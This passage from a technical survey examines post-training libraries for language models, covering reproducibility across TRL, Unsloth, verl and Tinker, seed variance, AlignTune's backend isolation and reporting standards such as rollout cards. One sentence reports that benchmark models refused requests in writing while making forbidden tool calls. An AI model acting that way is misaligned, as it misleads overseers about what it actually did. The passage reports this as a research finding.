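Hundal and colleagues also checked whether using another implementation could change a study's conclusions. They repeated experiments from a 2017 paper that recommends settings for DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as robot movements. With the DDPG code from Stable Baselines3, the recommended batch size was still the best, but the recommended network was no better than a smaller one, and the recommended reward scale had no advantage. They compared their runs with the paper's published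 results and didn't rerun the original code under their own, stricter statistical test. The stricter test or the new random seeds could explain part of the change.

We can't assume these gaps would be the same size in language models, which start from pretrained weights instead of learning from scratch. But language-model libraries also inherit defaults from other packages, as OXRL did with its sampler.

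### A ranking that held on three software stacks

In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (November 2026) reported a ranking that didn't change with the software. In on-policy distillation (OPD), a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores every token. This gives far more feedback than GRPO's single reward per response, so distillation might be expected to learn faster.

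The team measured accuracy against the total number of arithmetic operations. For each token the student writes, GRPO needs about 10 operations per student parameter, and distillation adds two per teacher parameter. With a student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion, distillation costs nearly five times as much per token. With a separately trained teacher, GRPO generally reached higher accuracy for the same computation. The team then repeated the comparison with other software:

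| Software | Student | Training problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl 0.7 development version, with the team's own distillation code | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | DAPO-Math-17K | GRPO ahead at every measured amount of computation |
| verl 0.8 development version, with its built-in distillation | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | DAPO-Math-17K | GRPO ahead at every measured amount of computation |
| Tinker | Qwen3.5-9B-Base after SFT | DeepMath-103K | 54.2% for GRPO and 1.3% for distillation on AIME 2024 |

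This is good evidence that the ranking wasn't specific to one codebase. But two of the stacks are versions of the same library, and the Tinker run also changed the model, the data and the settings, so the table can't show how much the software itself matters. In the Tinker run, almost 99% of the distilled model's responses reached the length limit, a failure so large that it would be noticeable despite ordinary differences between libraries.

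The ranking depended more on the setup than on the software. When the student generated one response per prompt instead of eight, distillation beat GRPO on mathematics with the same amount of computation, though not on code or mixed tasks. When the teacher was an earlier GRPO-trained copy of the student, distillation matched the teacher's accuracy with a fiftieth of the computation GRPO needed, not counting the computation used to train the teacher.

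Testing only one learning rate could also have reversed the result. Across five learning rates, GRPO's best score on three mathematics competitions ranged from 8.6% to 18.9%, and distillation's from 14.1% to 18.4% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. At GRPO's worst rate, distillation was therefore at least 5.5 points ahead. With the best rate for each method, GRPO led by half a point and needed less computation.

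### How much do repeated runs differ?

A gap between two methods means little if repeated runs of one method differ by as much. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports this variation for OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that trains models to use a computer. Across three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the main benchmarks and from 26.5% to 28.5% on the others.

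Individual benchmarks varied more. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the three runs scored 13.5%, 12.4% and 8.6%. Testing the same model twice changed most scores by between 0.3 and 3.7 points, and by about 11 points on a finance benchmark with only 50 tasks. The team saved the runs at different training steps and used another learning rate for one of them, so the spread includes the effect of small changes in settings as well as chance. It was still much smaller than the 7.6-point range the team found when they trained on eight different datasets.

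*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how a seed can change a ranking. It compares GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on AIME problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct.

| Seed | Cue-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@1 | Cue-GRPO, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
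| 42 | 8.6% | 7.6% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.2% | 8.7% | 46.7% | 44.4% |

The main experiment used seed 42, the only one of the three seeds with which Cue-GRPO leads on pass@1. The methods are practically tied on pass@1 when averaged over all three seeds. Cue-GRPO leads on pass@256 with every seed.

Small gaps can also be real. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared VEPO, another GRPO variant, with GRPO using three shared seeds at each of two model sizes. VEPO led by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six comparisons. A two-point lead that recurs across runs is much better evidence than a larger lead from one run. Scores can vary more between runs in other experiments. In *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026), the standard deviation across three GRPO runs reached 2.78 points on one measure.

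### Has anyone tested one method across several libraries?

No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of language models trained with the same method in several post-training libraries, using matched settings and several seeds per run. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) compares only the speed of TRL and verl on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. verl processed 2.5 times as many tokens per second as TRL on one moderation task and about twice as many on GSM8K.

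The Atari study by Hundal and colleagues has the right design, with matched hyperparameters and repeated runs, but involves no language models. Lyngkhoi and colleagues compared two backends, TRL and Unsloth, through one interface, but these share much of their code. The gap between OAT and verl in the experiments by Qi and colleagues is probably still the closest figure for separate libraries, though the training engines differed too.

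## What does one interface over two backends achieve?

AlignTune makes it easy to run the same experiment with TRL and with Unsloth, but its developers' tests are too small to show that the two give the same result. Lyngkhoi and colleagues described the toolkit, which comes from the company Lexsi Labs, in February 2026 and named three obstacles to alignment research. The first is backend interference, in which one library changes how another behaves in the same program. The second is that reward code is scattered across trainers, which makes it hard to find out which rewards an experiment used. The third is that other people can't easily repeat a pipeline held together by glue code.

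### How Unsloth changes TRL

A Python program normally loads one copy of each library, which all its code shares. When a program imports Unsloth, Unsloth replaces parts of the loaded Transformers and TRL libraries with faster versions, a technique called monkey patching. The rest of the program then uses the replacements without any edits to its code.

Some patches overwrite methods of an existing class. For Qwen3 models, Unsloth does this to several Transformers classes, including the one that computes attention, according to First Break AI's *Unsloth*. Other patches replace a whole class. The error log in Unsloth's *[Bug] Error Patching SFTTrainer* (2025), a user's bug report, shows that Unsloth generates the code for a new SFT trainer and gives it the name of TRL's own trainer. For that user, the generated code contained a syntax error, so the program crashed when it imported Unsloth.

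Import order matters because replacing a class affects only code that looks up its name afterwards. A script that imports `SFTTrainer` from TRL before importing Unsloth can keep the original trainer, while reversing the order gives it Unsloth's version. A script can also end up with a mixture of original and patched code, because modifying a class in place also affects code that imported it earlier.

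A GitHub user called oKatanaaa ran into this problem in early 2025. Training either broke or ran out of memory partway through, although Unsloth's own notebooks worked with nearly the same code. oKatanaaa took a whole day to find the cause. The program imported TRL before Unsloth, so the trainer patches had no effect. oKatanaaa then wrote a check that warns users when they import the libraries in the wrong order, and Unsloth's developers added it to the library. The warning appears in another user's log, copied on Good First Issue.

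oKatanaaa wanted Unsloth and didn't get all of it. Lyngkhoi and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which a researcher asks for plain TRL and gets a patched version. This should happen only if something in the same program imports Unsloth, so a script that uses TRL alone is safe. Researchers who want to compare the two libraries can also run each one in its own Python process. The danger is greatest in notebooks, where one process stays open for hours, and in toolkits that support both libraries, such as AlignTune itself.

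### How AlignTune keeps them apart

AlignTune has one function for SFT and another for preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The user passes the function a model, a dataset, the training settings and the name of a backend, which in AlignTune means a whole library. A component called the backend factory then builds the matching TRL or Unsloth trainer. Both trainers have the same commands for training, evaluating and saving a model, so the user can switch libraries by changing `backend="trl"` to `backend="unsloth"`.

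If the user chooses TRL, the factory sets three environment variables to block Unsloth's patches. If the user chooses Unsloth, the factory clears them before importing Unsloth. Before loading Unsloth, AlignTune checks that the installed versions of PyTorch and CUDA are suitable. It also accepts the backend's name as text, because importing AlignTune's internal list of backends could load Unsloth by accident.

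If Unsloth is missing or incompatible, the user gets an error message that suggests TRL. This is safer than silently switching to TRL, which could leave a researcher comparing TRL with itself. However, the *AlignTune* project page on PyPI advertises automatic backend selection and fallback, so anyone comparing backends should specify which one to use and check which one ran.

These safeguards all work before Unsloth loads, and Lyngkhoi and colleagues describe no way to remove its patches afterwards. Someone who trains with Unsloth in a notebook and then wants plain TRL would probably have to restart Python. Importing Unsloth late is also risky for Unsloth runs, because the program may have already loaded TRL, and that is the import order oKatanaaa lost a day to.

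Transformers now has an experimental feature that makes some patches easier to manage. Developers register each replacement, and users can list or clear the active ones, according to Hugging Face's *Monkey patching (experimental feature)*. Hugging Face recommends patching only as a last resort, partly because a replacement rule that matches too many class names can break a model without raising an error. The feature covers only Transformers model classes, so it couldn't track Unsloth's replacements for TRL's trainers.

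### Rewards and configuration

AlignTune keeps its reward functions in a registry, a list that connects each function to a name. Users can combine functions by weighting them. In one example by Lyngkhoi and colleagues, the reward is 0.3 times a length score, plus 0.4 times a sentiment score, plus 0.3 times a safety score. A response with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 1 would get a reward of 0.77. Because the functions have names, a configuration file can record which ones a run used.

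Lyngkhoi and colleagues report 43 built-in reward functions, but their catalogue lists 39 and the project page gives "27+". The catalogue includes functions for honesty, hallucination and medical accuracy, which are hard to score automatically, and the team reports no test of whether these scores agree with human judgment. They also don't explain what score a response gets if a reward function crashes, and existing libraries differ on this.

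AlignTune can also train a neural reward model on the scores from these functions and then use it in PPO. This reward model learns to predict the functions' scores, not human preferences.

AlignTune's configuration system specifies the type of value each setting takes, so it can reject a missing field or a word in place of a number before training starts. AlignTune also estimates how much GPU memory the run will need. Users can save the settings in a file and share it.

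A shared file helps only if it contains everything that affects the result. The team's example file for DPO includes the learning rate, batch size and $\beta$, but no seed or software versions. In their GRPO experiment, Lyngkhoi and colleagues did specify the loss, choosing the average per response. That is no longer TRL's default, so a reader who copied the other settings but omitted this one could train with a different loss.

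The team also published conflicting settings for a demonstration model, an assistant for wealth management customers. Their sample code uses a LoRA rank of 6 and an effective batch size of 4, but the appendix lists 16 for both. Running the sample code would therefore train a different model from the one the appendix describes.

### The DPO and GRPO experiments

Lyngkhoi and colleagues compared the two backends once with DPO and once with GRPO:

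| Setting | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | phi-2 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| Training data | half of a set of preference pairs | 1,000 GSM8K problems |
| Precision | 4-bit | BF16 |
| Maximum length | 500 steps | 200 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| LoRA rank and $\alpha$ | 16 and 16 | 16 and 32 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Responses per prompt | – | 4 |
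| Seed | "Default" | 42 |
| Results in the charts | reward margin, win rate, training time | accuracy, training time |

The reward margin is the gap between the rewards that DPO implicitly gives the preferred and rejected responses. The team measured it on the last 5% of the dataset, which they held out from training. In the GRPO experiment, a response earned up to 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for showing its reasoning, and lost points for leaving the final answer out of the required box.

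With GRPO, Unsloth was 1.28 times as fast as TRL and reached similar accuracy. The team reports that Unsloth also trained faster than TRL with DPO and matched its quality.

The speed result is plausible but incompletely reported. Lyngkhoi and colleagues say that the gain depends on the GPU, but the appendix meant to list the hardware doesn't name a GPU. They also say that Unsloth used less memory, though neither chart shows memory use. The 1.28× speedup is well below the figure of up to 2× in Hugging Face's *Unsloth Integration*, but that figure is a best case for training in general, not a prediction for GRPO.

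### Can researchers ignore the choice of backend?

From these experiments, Lyngkhoi and colleagues conclude that researchers can choose a backend for its speed "without introducing confounding variance", meaning that if one method beats another, the backend isn't the reason. The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the team lists only one seed setting for each experiment and reports no repeated runs or error bars.

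If both GRPO models solved exactly 70% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their scores would extend about 3.5 points in each direction, assuming the scores are independent. That interval reflects only the variation from which problems are in the test. Training again with another seed would add more. The team's sample code for evaluating a model of this kind uses only 100 problems, which would widen the interval to about 13 points in each direction.

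An equivalence test would be more convincing. Researchers choose a gap they consider too small to matter, then collect enough runs to show that the true gap is smaller. If scores varied between seeds as much as DPO's did in OXRL, researchers would need about 23 runs per backend for an 80% chance of showing that two equally good backends are within two points of each other. Using the same seeds and data order for both might reduce this number.

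The experiments also can't show whether the backend changes the ranking of two methods, because the DPO and GRPO experiments used different models, data and measures. Suppose DPO scores 70% with either backend, while GRPO scores 72% with TRL and 69% with Unsloth. GRPO would then rank above DPO only when run with TRL. A test for this effect would have to run both methods with both backends on the same model and benchmark.

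Even a perfect match between TRL and Unsloth would be weak evidence about other libraries, because the two share so much code. In Hugging Face's example, the user loads a model with Unsloth and passes it to TRL's standard SFT trainer.

Hugging Face says Unsloth's hand-written GPU code has no approximation error. This probably means Unsloth computes the same formulas without shortcuts, but rounding can still differ. Both experiments trained small LoRA adapters on small models for a few hundred steps, so they don't show whether backends agree in long reinforcement learning runs on large models, where small numerical differences have caused training to collapse.

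### What did the isolation test show?

Lyngkhoi and colleagues say that TRL runs with isolation enabled matched runs in an environment without Unsloth installed. They compared speed, memory use and final scores, but published no numbers for any of them.

Similar final scores are also weak evidence of isolation, because the team found similar scores even when it used Unsloth on purpose. A more direct test would check whether the classes in memory still contain the original code. The team could also have run TRL twice with the same seed and deterministic settings, once with Unsloth installed and once without, and compared the loss at every step.

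The most important missing experiment is a TRL run with Unsloth's patches active and isolation switched off. Without it, we don't know how much interference changes a result. oKatanaaa's report shows that the wrong import order can crash a run or use too much memory, but it doesn't show that a run can finish normally with a different score.

This leaves a tension in the argument for AlignTune between isolating the two backends and treating them as interchangeable. If Unsloth's patches don't affect the final score, accidentally applying them to a TRL run would mainly change its speed, memory use and stability, which would be a minor problem for comparing the accuracy of methods. If the patches do affect the score, interference is serious, but researchers can't treat the backends as interchangeable. Isolation is still useful in either case, because a result reported as TRL's should come from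 a run without Unsloth's patches.

A shared interface also can't stop people from reading too much into small differences in scores. Lyngkhoi and colleagues trained the wealth management assistant with SFT and then DPO, and compared its answers with reference answers. DPO raised one similarity measure, BERTScore, from 0.9134 to 0.9142 and lowered another, ROUGE-L, from 0.4182 to 0.4113. The team took the BERTScore increase to mean a more professional tone and greater accuracy. A change of 0.0008 is far too small to support that claim, and they reported no repeated runs.

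### Comparison with TRL and OpenRLHF

Lyngkhoi and colleagues compare AlignTune with TRL, trlX and OpenRLHF on eight features. AlignTune gets a full mark for all eight and is the only tool to get a full mark for any of them.

The marks for reward models are the hardest to defend. The table lists neither TRL nor OpenRLHF as having a reward model pipeline. But Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, from the documentation for TRL 0.11.2, already describes a trainer for reward models. TRL users can pass the finished model to the GRPO trainer and combine it with their own reward functions, according to a copy of the documentation on Mintlify. OpenRLHF's guide covers reward model training, and its documentation explains how to take rewards from a trained model, a remote server or a Python function that combines several goals. The marks make sense only if the row refers to AlignTune's method of training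 a reward model on the output of rules.

TRL gets partial credit in the table for built-in reward functions. This is fair because it includes some, such as a check for correct answers. OpenRLHF's mark for multiple backends is out of date because of Molt.

The choice of tools in the table also favours AlignTune. It includes trlX, which had already fallen out of use, but not verl, NeMo-RL or ms-swift. All three support more than one training engine, though they don't offer a choice between TRL and Unsloth.

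The AlignTune paper and project page are both inconsistent about whether GSPO, a variant of GRPO, works with Unsloth. Lyngkhoi and colleagues write in one passage that GSPO works only with TRL, but they list it under both backends in their table of methods. The project page also lists GSPO under both and links to a notebook for GSPO with Unsloth, but omits it from the list of Unsloth methods. The notebook is the best sign that the combination works. Users would still need to check the settings, since Hugging Face recommends clip limits of 0.0003 and 0.0004 for GSPO, far below the usual 0.2 for GRPO.

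The licence is unclear too. The project page says that AlignTune uses the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. It also says that commercial users need a separate licence and that AlignTune isn't open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, although Lyngkhoi and colleagues call it open-sourced. A company would have to ask Lexsi Labs which terms apply before using it in a product.

Version 0.1.7 came out on 23 February 2026, according to the *AlignTune* package record. Development continued, and in August ram-lexsi published a test model, *aligntune-testrun-RAFT*, trained with a method that wasn't in the original table. The model's page advertises support for any open-source model, algorithm and backend. Lyngkhoi and colleagues had been more careful, saying they didn't promise support for all model families or the same features in both backends.

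### How much work does AlignTune save?

Lyngkhoi and colleagues show that a user can start a basic SFT run with three Python statements, but they didn't compare how long people took or how often they made mistakes with and without AlignTune. Code length is also a poor measure of effort, since oKatanaaa lost a day because of the order of a few import lines.

Someone who regularly switches between TRL and Unsloth is most likely to benefit from AlignTune, because they need only one set of commands and don't have to remember which library to import first. Someone who uses only TRL gains less, mainly the reward functions, configuration checks and evaluation tools. AlignTune doesn't help a team that needs Megatron or wants to move a project to verl, because it supports neither.

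The shared interface also moves some of the work to AlignTune's developers, who write separate trainer classes for TRL and Unsloth on a common base. Their table of ten methods marks 19 of the 20 combinations of method and backend as supported, and a change in TRL or Unsloth could break any of them. The developers can fix a break once for all users, but users may have to wait for a new AlignTune release before they can safely upgrade TRL.

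## Which other remedies have been tried, and is some fragmentation useful?

Some fragmentation is useful, because different engines suit different hardware and a second implementation can reveal a bug in the first. Most remedies therefore keep the separate libraries and standardize one part of the work. AlignTune standardizes the commands for TRL and Unsloth, and other projects standardize different parts.

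| Remedy | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Stable contract, as in TRL 1.0 | the commands a script uses, from one version to the next | numerical results, experimental methods |
| Training interface, as in Tinker | the user's training loop, data and rewards | engines, precision, built-in losses |
| One function per method, as in Training Hub | the names of the common settings | the library that does the training |
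| Common environment interface | tasks, tools and scoring | the trainer and how it runs each episode |
| Published record, as in a rollout card | the evidence behind a score | everything in the next run |

### TRL's stable core

Before version 1.0, a change in TRL could immediately break Axolotl and Unsloth, because both build on its trainers. Hugging Face writes that TRL's developers never decided to turn their research code into a library, but found that others already relied on it as one. With version 1.0, released on 31 March 2026, they promised to keep part of TRL stable.

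The stable part follows semantic versioning, a numbering rule under which any change that breaks existing code requires a new first number, such as 2.0. In March, the stable part covered SFT, DPO, reward model training, GRPO and RLOO, which is similar to GRPO and compares each response with the average of the others. Newer methods go into a separate experimental module. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental*, developers can change or remove anything in that module in any release without warning, and may not fix its bugs promptly.

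A method moves to the stable part when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. Hugging Face has since moved its distillation trainer there, and KTO is now one of the main trainers, alongside DPO. The first version number stayed the same from 1.1.0 to 1.12.0, so if TRL's developers kept to their rule, none of those releases broke the stable interface. In the March comparison of nine libraries, Hugging Face gave a full mark for semantic versioning only to TRL, its own library.

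The contract protects scripts from breaking, but it doesn't guarantee that their results stay the same. If TRL's developers fix a mistake in a loss, or vLLM's developers change how it samples, the same script can still run but train a different model. Comparisons within TRL can also mix stable and experimental code. In March, DPO was stable and ORPO was experimental, so a researcher comparing them was using code with different levels of maintenance.

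### The case against shared abstractions

Developers could reduce duplication inside a library by writing the code its methods share only once. TRL's developers mostly avoid this. Their DPO and KTO trainers have no shared parent class for training on fixed data, and each has its own code for assembling batches. Large parts of the GRPO and RLOO trainers are almost identical.

Their main reason is that nobody knows which parts will stay common. Their main example is the reward model, which DPO doesn't use and GRPO often replaces with a short checking function.

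Hugging Face also introduced a class called Judge to unify the different ways of evaluating a model's outputs, but people hardly used it because it didn't match how they worked. It remains in the code mostly as a leftover, and Hugging Face now thinks separate implementations would have served users better.

Copying code also keeps changes local. If KTO has its own trainer, a developer can edit it without accidentally changing DPO, which could happen if the two methods shared a class. Hugging Face says that duplication is manageable, and makes closely related methods easier to maintain, if developers keep the copies aligned. This is an experienced team's judgment, and Hugging Face gives no figures for maintenance time.

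The copies and their default settings can diverge. If someone fixes a fault in the GRPO trainer but leaves it in the RLOO trainer, a comparison of the two methods becomes partly a comparison of corrected code with faulty code. Tests can catch some of these differences. For a group of four responses, RLOO's advantages should be exactly 4/3 of GRPO's before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so developers can give both trainers the same rewards and check the ratio.

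Hugging Face's argument is strongest against abstractions meant to describe what all methods have in common. It is weaker against an interface made of basic operations, such as generating text and computing a gradient, because those have stayed in use through each change of method.

### The Tinker interface

Tinker, the managed service from Thinking Machines Lab, has an interface of this kind. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation, the user writes a training loop in Python and runs it on a computer without a GPU, while the company's servers do the heavy computation. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists four functions that connect the two:

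- `sample` generates text from the current model.
- `forward_backward` computes gradients.
- `optim_step` updates the weights.
- `save_state` saves the state of the training run.

For one GRPO step, the loop calls `sample` to get, say, eight responses to each prompt. The user's own code scores the responses and turns the scores into advantages. The loop then passes the tokens and advantages to `forward_backward` and calls `optim_step`. The loop doesn't depend on how many GPUs the server has or how it splits the model across them, and the user can train a different model by changing one string.

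Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) want this interface to become an open standard, as OpenAI's did for generating text. They say code for a new method runs only in its author's framework, and that porting it takes days or weeks, if anyone does it at all. In February 2026, their team announced that SkyRL could run any Tinker script on a researcher's own GPUs without code changes.

ModelScope's Twinkle also accepts Tinker scripts and adds its own functions, according to ModelScope's *twinkle kit*. Existing scripts need an extra call that patches Tinker's client to contact a Twinkle server. ModelScope's *Tinker Client* places that call before the program imports the client, so import order matters, as it does with Unsloth. *MinT* (2026) describes another Tinker-compatible service, for reinforcement learning with LoRA. The service records which adapter generated each rollout, which researchers need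 to know to report how old their rollouts were.

Other systems use a similar design. *OpenTinker* (2026) separates the user's environment code from managed training, and *JoyNexus* (2026) extends the approach to models that control robots. Together AI's *API Reference* lists functions named `forward_backward` and `optim_step` for training either an adapter or all of a model's weights. Tinker supports only LoRA, so researchers who need full fine-tuning have to use another system.

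LoRA suits these services because many users can share one copy of the base model. Ten teams training Qwen3-30B-A3B separately would need ten copies of its 60 gigabytes of weights, but on a shared server they would need one copy and ten small adapters. ModelScope's *Twinkle vs veRL* lists this sharing as a feature that Twinkle has and verl lacks. However, verl has more reinforcement learning methods, including DAPO and REINFORCE++.

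Tinker launched in October 2025 with 14 models, and Thinking Machines Lab added more than 20 others over the next year. Its first users were AI researchers, but demand from companies has since shifted the developers' focus towards speed, security and inference. SkyRL has reached version 0.4.0, and its developers list seven projects that use it, including OpenThoughts-Agent. The list doesn't show how many of them use the Tinker interface.

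A script that runs unchanged on another server can still train a different model, because the server determines the engines and their numerical precision. The built-in losses are another risk. Users select them by name, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*, so every compatible server must use the same formula for each name, including the same rule for averaging tokens. If servers differ, these names will cause the same confusion that `grpo` causes in configuration files.

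Researchers can avoid this by writing the loss in their own script with `forward_backward_custom`, but that function requires an extra forward pass. DPO would probably need the function, since the built-in losses cover only policy gradients and the cross-entropy loss used in SFT. The interface could then make DPO look slower than GRPO in a comparison of training times on Tinker.

Twinkle's compatibility with Tinker is also one-way, since a script that uses Twinkle's extra functions won't run on Tinker. Because one company controls the original interface, developers of the open versions must either follow that company's changes or let their versions diverge.

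### Training Hub and AutoAlign

Red Hat's Training Hub gives each training method its own Python function and keeps common settings, such as the learning rate and data path, the same across functions. Each function passes the work to an existing library. In April 2026, Red Hat listed Unsloth for LoRA, InstructLab-Training for full SFT, and Mini-Trainer for OSFT, a method for teaching a model new skills without losing old ones. The list included no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

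Training Hub's design is convenient for someone who wants a trained model and doesn't care which library produced it, but it is less suitable for comparing methods. Switching from LoRA to full SFT also switches the library from Unsloth to InstructLab-Training, so a gap in scores could come from either change. A user who wants full SFT with a different library would have to leave Training Hub or wait for Red Hat to add it, although Red Hat describes the design as avoiding lock-in.

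*AUTOALIGN* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the ecosystem as fragmented and presents a toolkit that covers more of the process. The toolkit can write prompts, generate preference data, train a model and evaluate it, mainly for methods that need few human labels. It uses Megatron, DeepSpeed, vLLM and code adapted from TRL.

AutoAlign's users can run DPO with Megatron or with Hugging Face's trainer. In a test with a 72-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, Megatron processed 5,000 examples in 10 minutes, about four times as fast as Hugging Face's trainer, which took 39 minutes. The team reports the speeds as 517 and 129 iterations per second, but these numbers fit the times only if they are examples per minute.

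Lu and colleagues also used AutoAlign to repeat earlier research, including work on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. This method raised a Mistral model's score on a safety benchmark from 0.54 to 0.86. However, the team adjusted some of the original settings and changed how another method, RLCD, produces its pairs of responses. The results show that the toolkit can run methods of these kinds, but not whether the original findings hold.

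### Common interfaces for environments

An environment supplies the tasks, tools and scores, and a trainer updates the model. If all trainers connected to environments in the same way, researchers could run two libraries on the same tasks. In *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026) found no standard way to connect them. They built the same environments in six frameworks, all launched in 2025, and concluded that each was adequate.

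The frameworks differ in how much they include and where they run. OpenEnv, from Meta's PyTorch team, runs the environment as a separate server and leaves the tasks and the trainer to the user. Verifiers runs inside the training program and comes with support for datasets, tools and scoring. A separate server has its own packages, which can't conflict with the trainer's. A single program is easier to set up and avoids network delays.

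Many of the differences are just names. A reward function is a `Rubric` in OpenEnv and Verifiers, but an address ending in `/verify` in NVIDIA's NeMo Gym. Other differences can affect training. The Open Reward Standard (ORS) attaches a reward to every tool call, while NeMo Gym scores the finished episode. GEM, which copies an older interface for game-playing agents, distinguishes an episode that reached its natural end from one that ran out of time. ORS has a single flag for a finished episode, so someone moving an environment from GEM to ORS has to decide how to treat episodes that ran out of time.

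Even when libraries share an environment, the trainer controls part of each episode. In the tests by Kolavi and colleagues, the trainer ran the conversation with the model, so it set the length of an episode, how to read the model's tool calls and when to retry. Two libraries could therefore use the same environment and still give the model different chances of success.

By May 2026, Hugging Face Spaces hosted more than 4,000 environments, and two other catalogues had several thousand more. Kolavi and colleagues expected the field to settle on fewer protocols within a year, and named ORS and MCP. MCP is a general protocol for connecting models to tools, and OpenEnv already uses it. Some libraries have added connections to other frameworks instead of choosing one standard. SkyRL has its own collection of environments, and in February its developers added support for the Harbor framework.

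### The rollout card

Masters and colleagues take a different approach with the rollout card, which leaves everyone's software alone and standardises what researchers publish. A card contains:

- a record of each episode, with the task, the model's messages and tool calls, the environment's replies, the timing and any failures
- the rules that turned those episodes into each published score
- a "drops manifest" for each score, which lists the episodes and fields that the rule left out
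- a note of anything withheld for privacy, licensing or other reasons

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 45 and crashes on 10. One paper might report 45% and another might leave out the crashes and report 50%. A reader with the card can calculate both rates.

The team rescored archived results under different rules to test how much such rules matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the agent SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 problems, and the competing system Agentless submitted none for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if a missing solution counts as a failure, but by 13.3 if only submitted solutions count. On MLE-Bench, which uses data science competitions, the pass rate was 34.2% when passing meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. On τ-bench, a test of tool use, changing the grader reversed the ranking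 of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Scores on the simpler tests, HumanEval and GPQA, where the model gives one answer per question, moved by no more than one point. Scores moved much more on agent tests, whose episodes leave more room for choices about what counts as an attempt or a success.

Full records also let other people study new questions without new runs. Masters and colleagues examined 4,855 responses that an existing benchmark had labelled safe, and found that 1,002 included a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of these, the model refused the request in writing while making the forbidden call.

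Masters and colleagues acknowledge that cards don't stop researchers from choosing a flattering score or publishing only some of their runs. They built support for cards into their own library, ERGON, and published 21 exports, but any framework can write the same format. Producing cards also takes work, so widespread use would be more likely if libraries such as TRL and verl created them automatically.

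### What a training report should state

A rollout card describes what a model did but not how the training engine computed its loss, so a paper about a training method also needs a separate record of that computation.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The library's exact commit and all settings, including defaults | TRL's default GRPO loss has changed over time |
| Versions and precision of the training and inference engines | moving from vLLM V0 to V1 changed PipelineRL's reward curve |
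| Loss aggregation, reward scaling, KL penalty, clip limits and treatment of truncated responses | GRPO runs can differ in every one of these |
| The correction for training-inference mismatch and the maximum age of rollouts | libraries use different caps and delays |
| The chat template and the tokens that count towards the loss | two libraries can train on different text |
| Failed, crashed and skipped rollouts, in training and evaluation | some libraries give them zero and others drop them |
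| The seeds and what each one controls | OXRL's seeds didn't change the order of the examples |
| How many settings the team tried for each method | more attempts raise the best score by chance |
| The answer checker and the rule for choosing a checkpoint | SimPO ranked first or fourth at 7B depending on the checker |

A library could write most of this to a file at the start of a run, because it already has the settings and package versions in memory. Some developers publish parts of it by hand. SkyRL's developers, for example, name the exact commit needed to repeat their first published results. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* matches papers with the TRL trainers that implement their methods, which helps readers set up a similar run but can't show what the original team's software did.

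Even if no code is merged, records like these let readers check whether two papers used the same loss under the name GRPO, install the version a team used, and score old outputs with a new checker. Readers can also spot suspicious results, such as identical losses from supposedly different seeds.

When two papers differ in more than one way, even good records can't show which difference produced the gap in their results. If one paper used verl with a per-response average and the other used TRL with a token average, someone still has to run an experiment that changes only the library or only the averaging method. For a team that wants to move a method to another library, records provide only a precise description of what to copy.

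### Where diversity helps

The timings from AutoAlign and ms-swift strongly support having several training engines. Megatron was far faster on some large models, while simpler engines are easier to use with Hugging Face checkpoints and for small experiments. But each toolkit lets users choose between engines, so having several engines doesn't necessarily require a separate library for each.

Separate libraries make more sense for trying out new ideas. Several teams built asynchronous training before TRL had it, because it affected most of the training loop and they didn't have to keep a library with millions of downloads stable. Even Hugging Face, which develops TRL, tells contributors to start a new idea in their own copy of the code or in a separate repository, and to bring it into TRL's experimental module only when it is ready for early users.

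Independent implementations can also expose each other's bugs. vLLM's developers find mistakes by comparing their models' outputs with those from Transformers, and a second codebase might have revealed OXRL's seed problem sooner. This works only if the code is independent and someone compares the results. SkyRL includes code from verl, OpenRLHF and NeMo-RL, so it may share their mistakes. The gradient accumulation error persisted for years in several libraries, partly because their matching results looked normal.

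The drawback of fragmentation is duplicated maintenance. Most of the additions Pan counted repeated work already done in another library. These duplicates would be more useful if developers checked them against each other. They could share a small file of token probabilities and rewards, with the correct loss for each, and test every library on it. This would catch many errors in loss functions and still let each team use its own engines. It wouldn't catch faults in data loading or differences between inference engines.

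Different names for the same setting, incompatible adapter formats and undocumented rules for failed rewards are much harder to justify, because they don't make training faster or help anyone discover a better method. They are also the easiest differences to remove, because developers can agree on names and formats without agreeing on how to build a training loop.

Tools meant to unify post-training can add to the fragmentation. AutoAlign, AlignTune and Training Hub each add another set of commands for users to learn and dependencies for developers to maintain. AutoAlign's team described the ecosystem as fragmented in 2025, and Hugging Face's comparison of nine post-training libraries the following year did not include AutoAlign.

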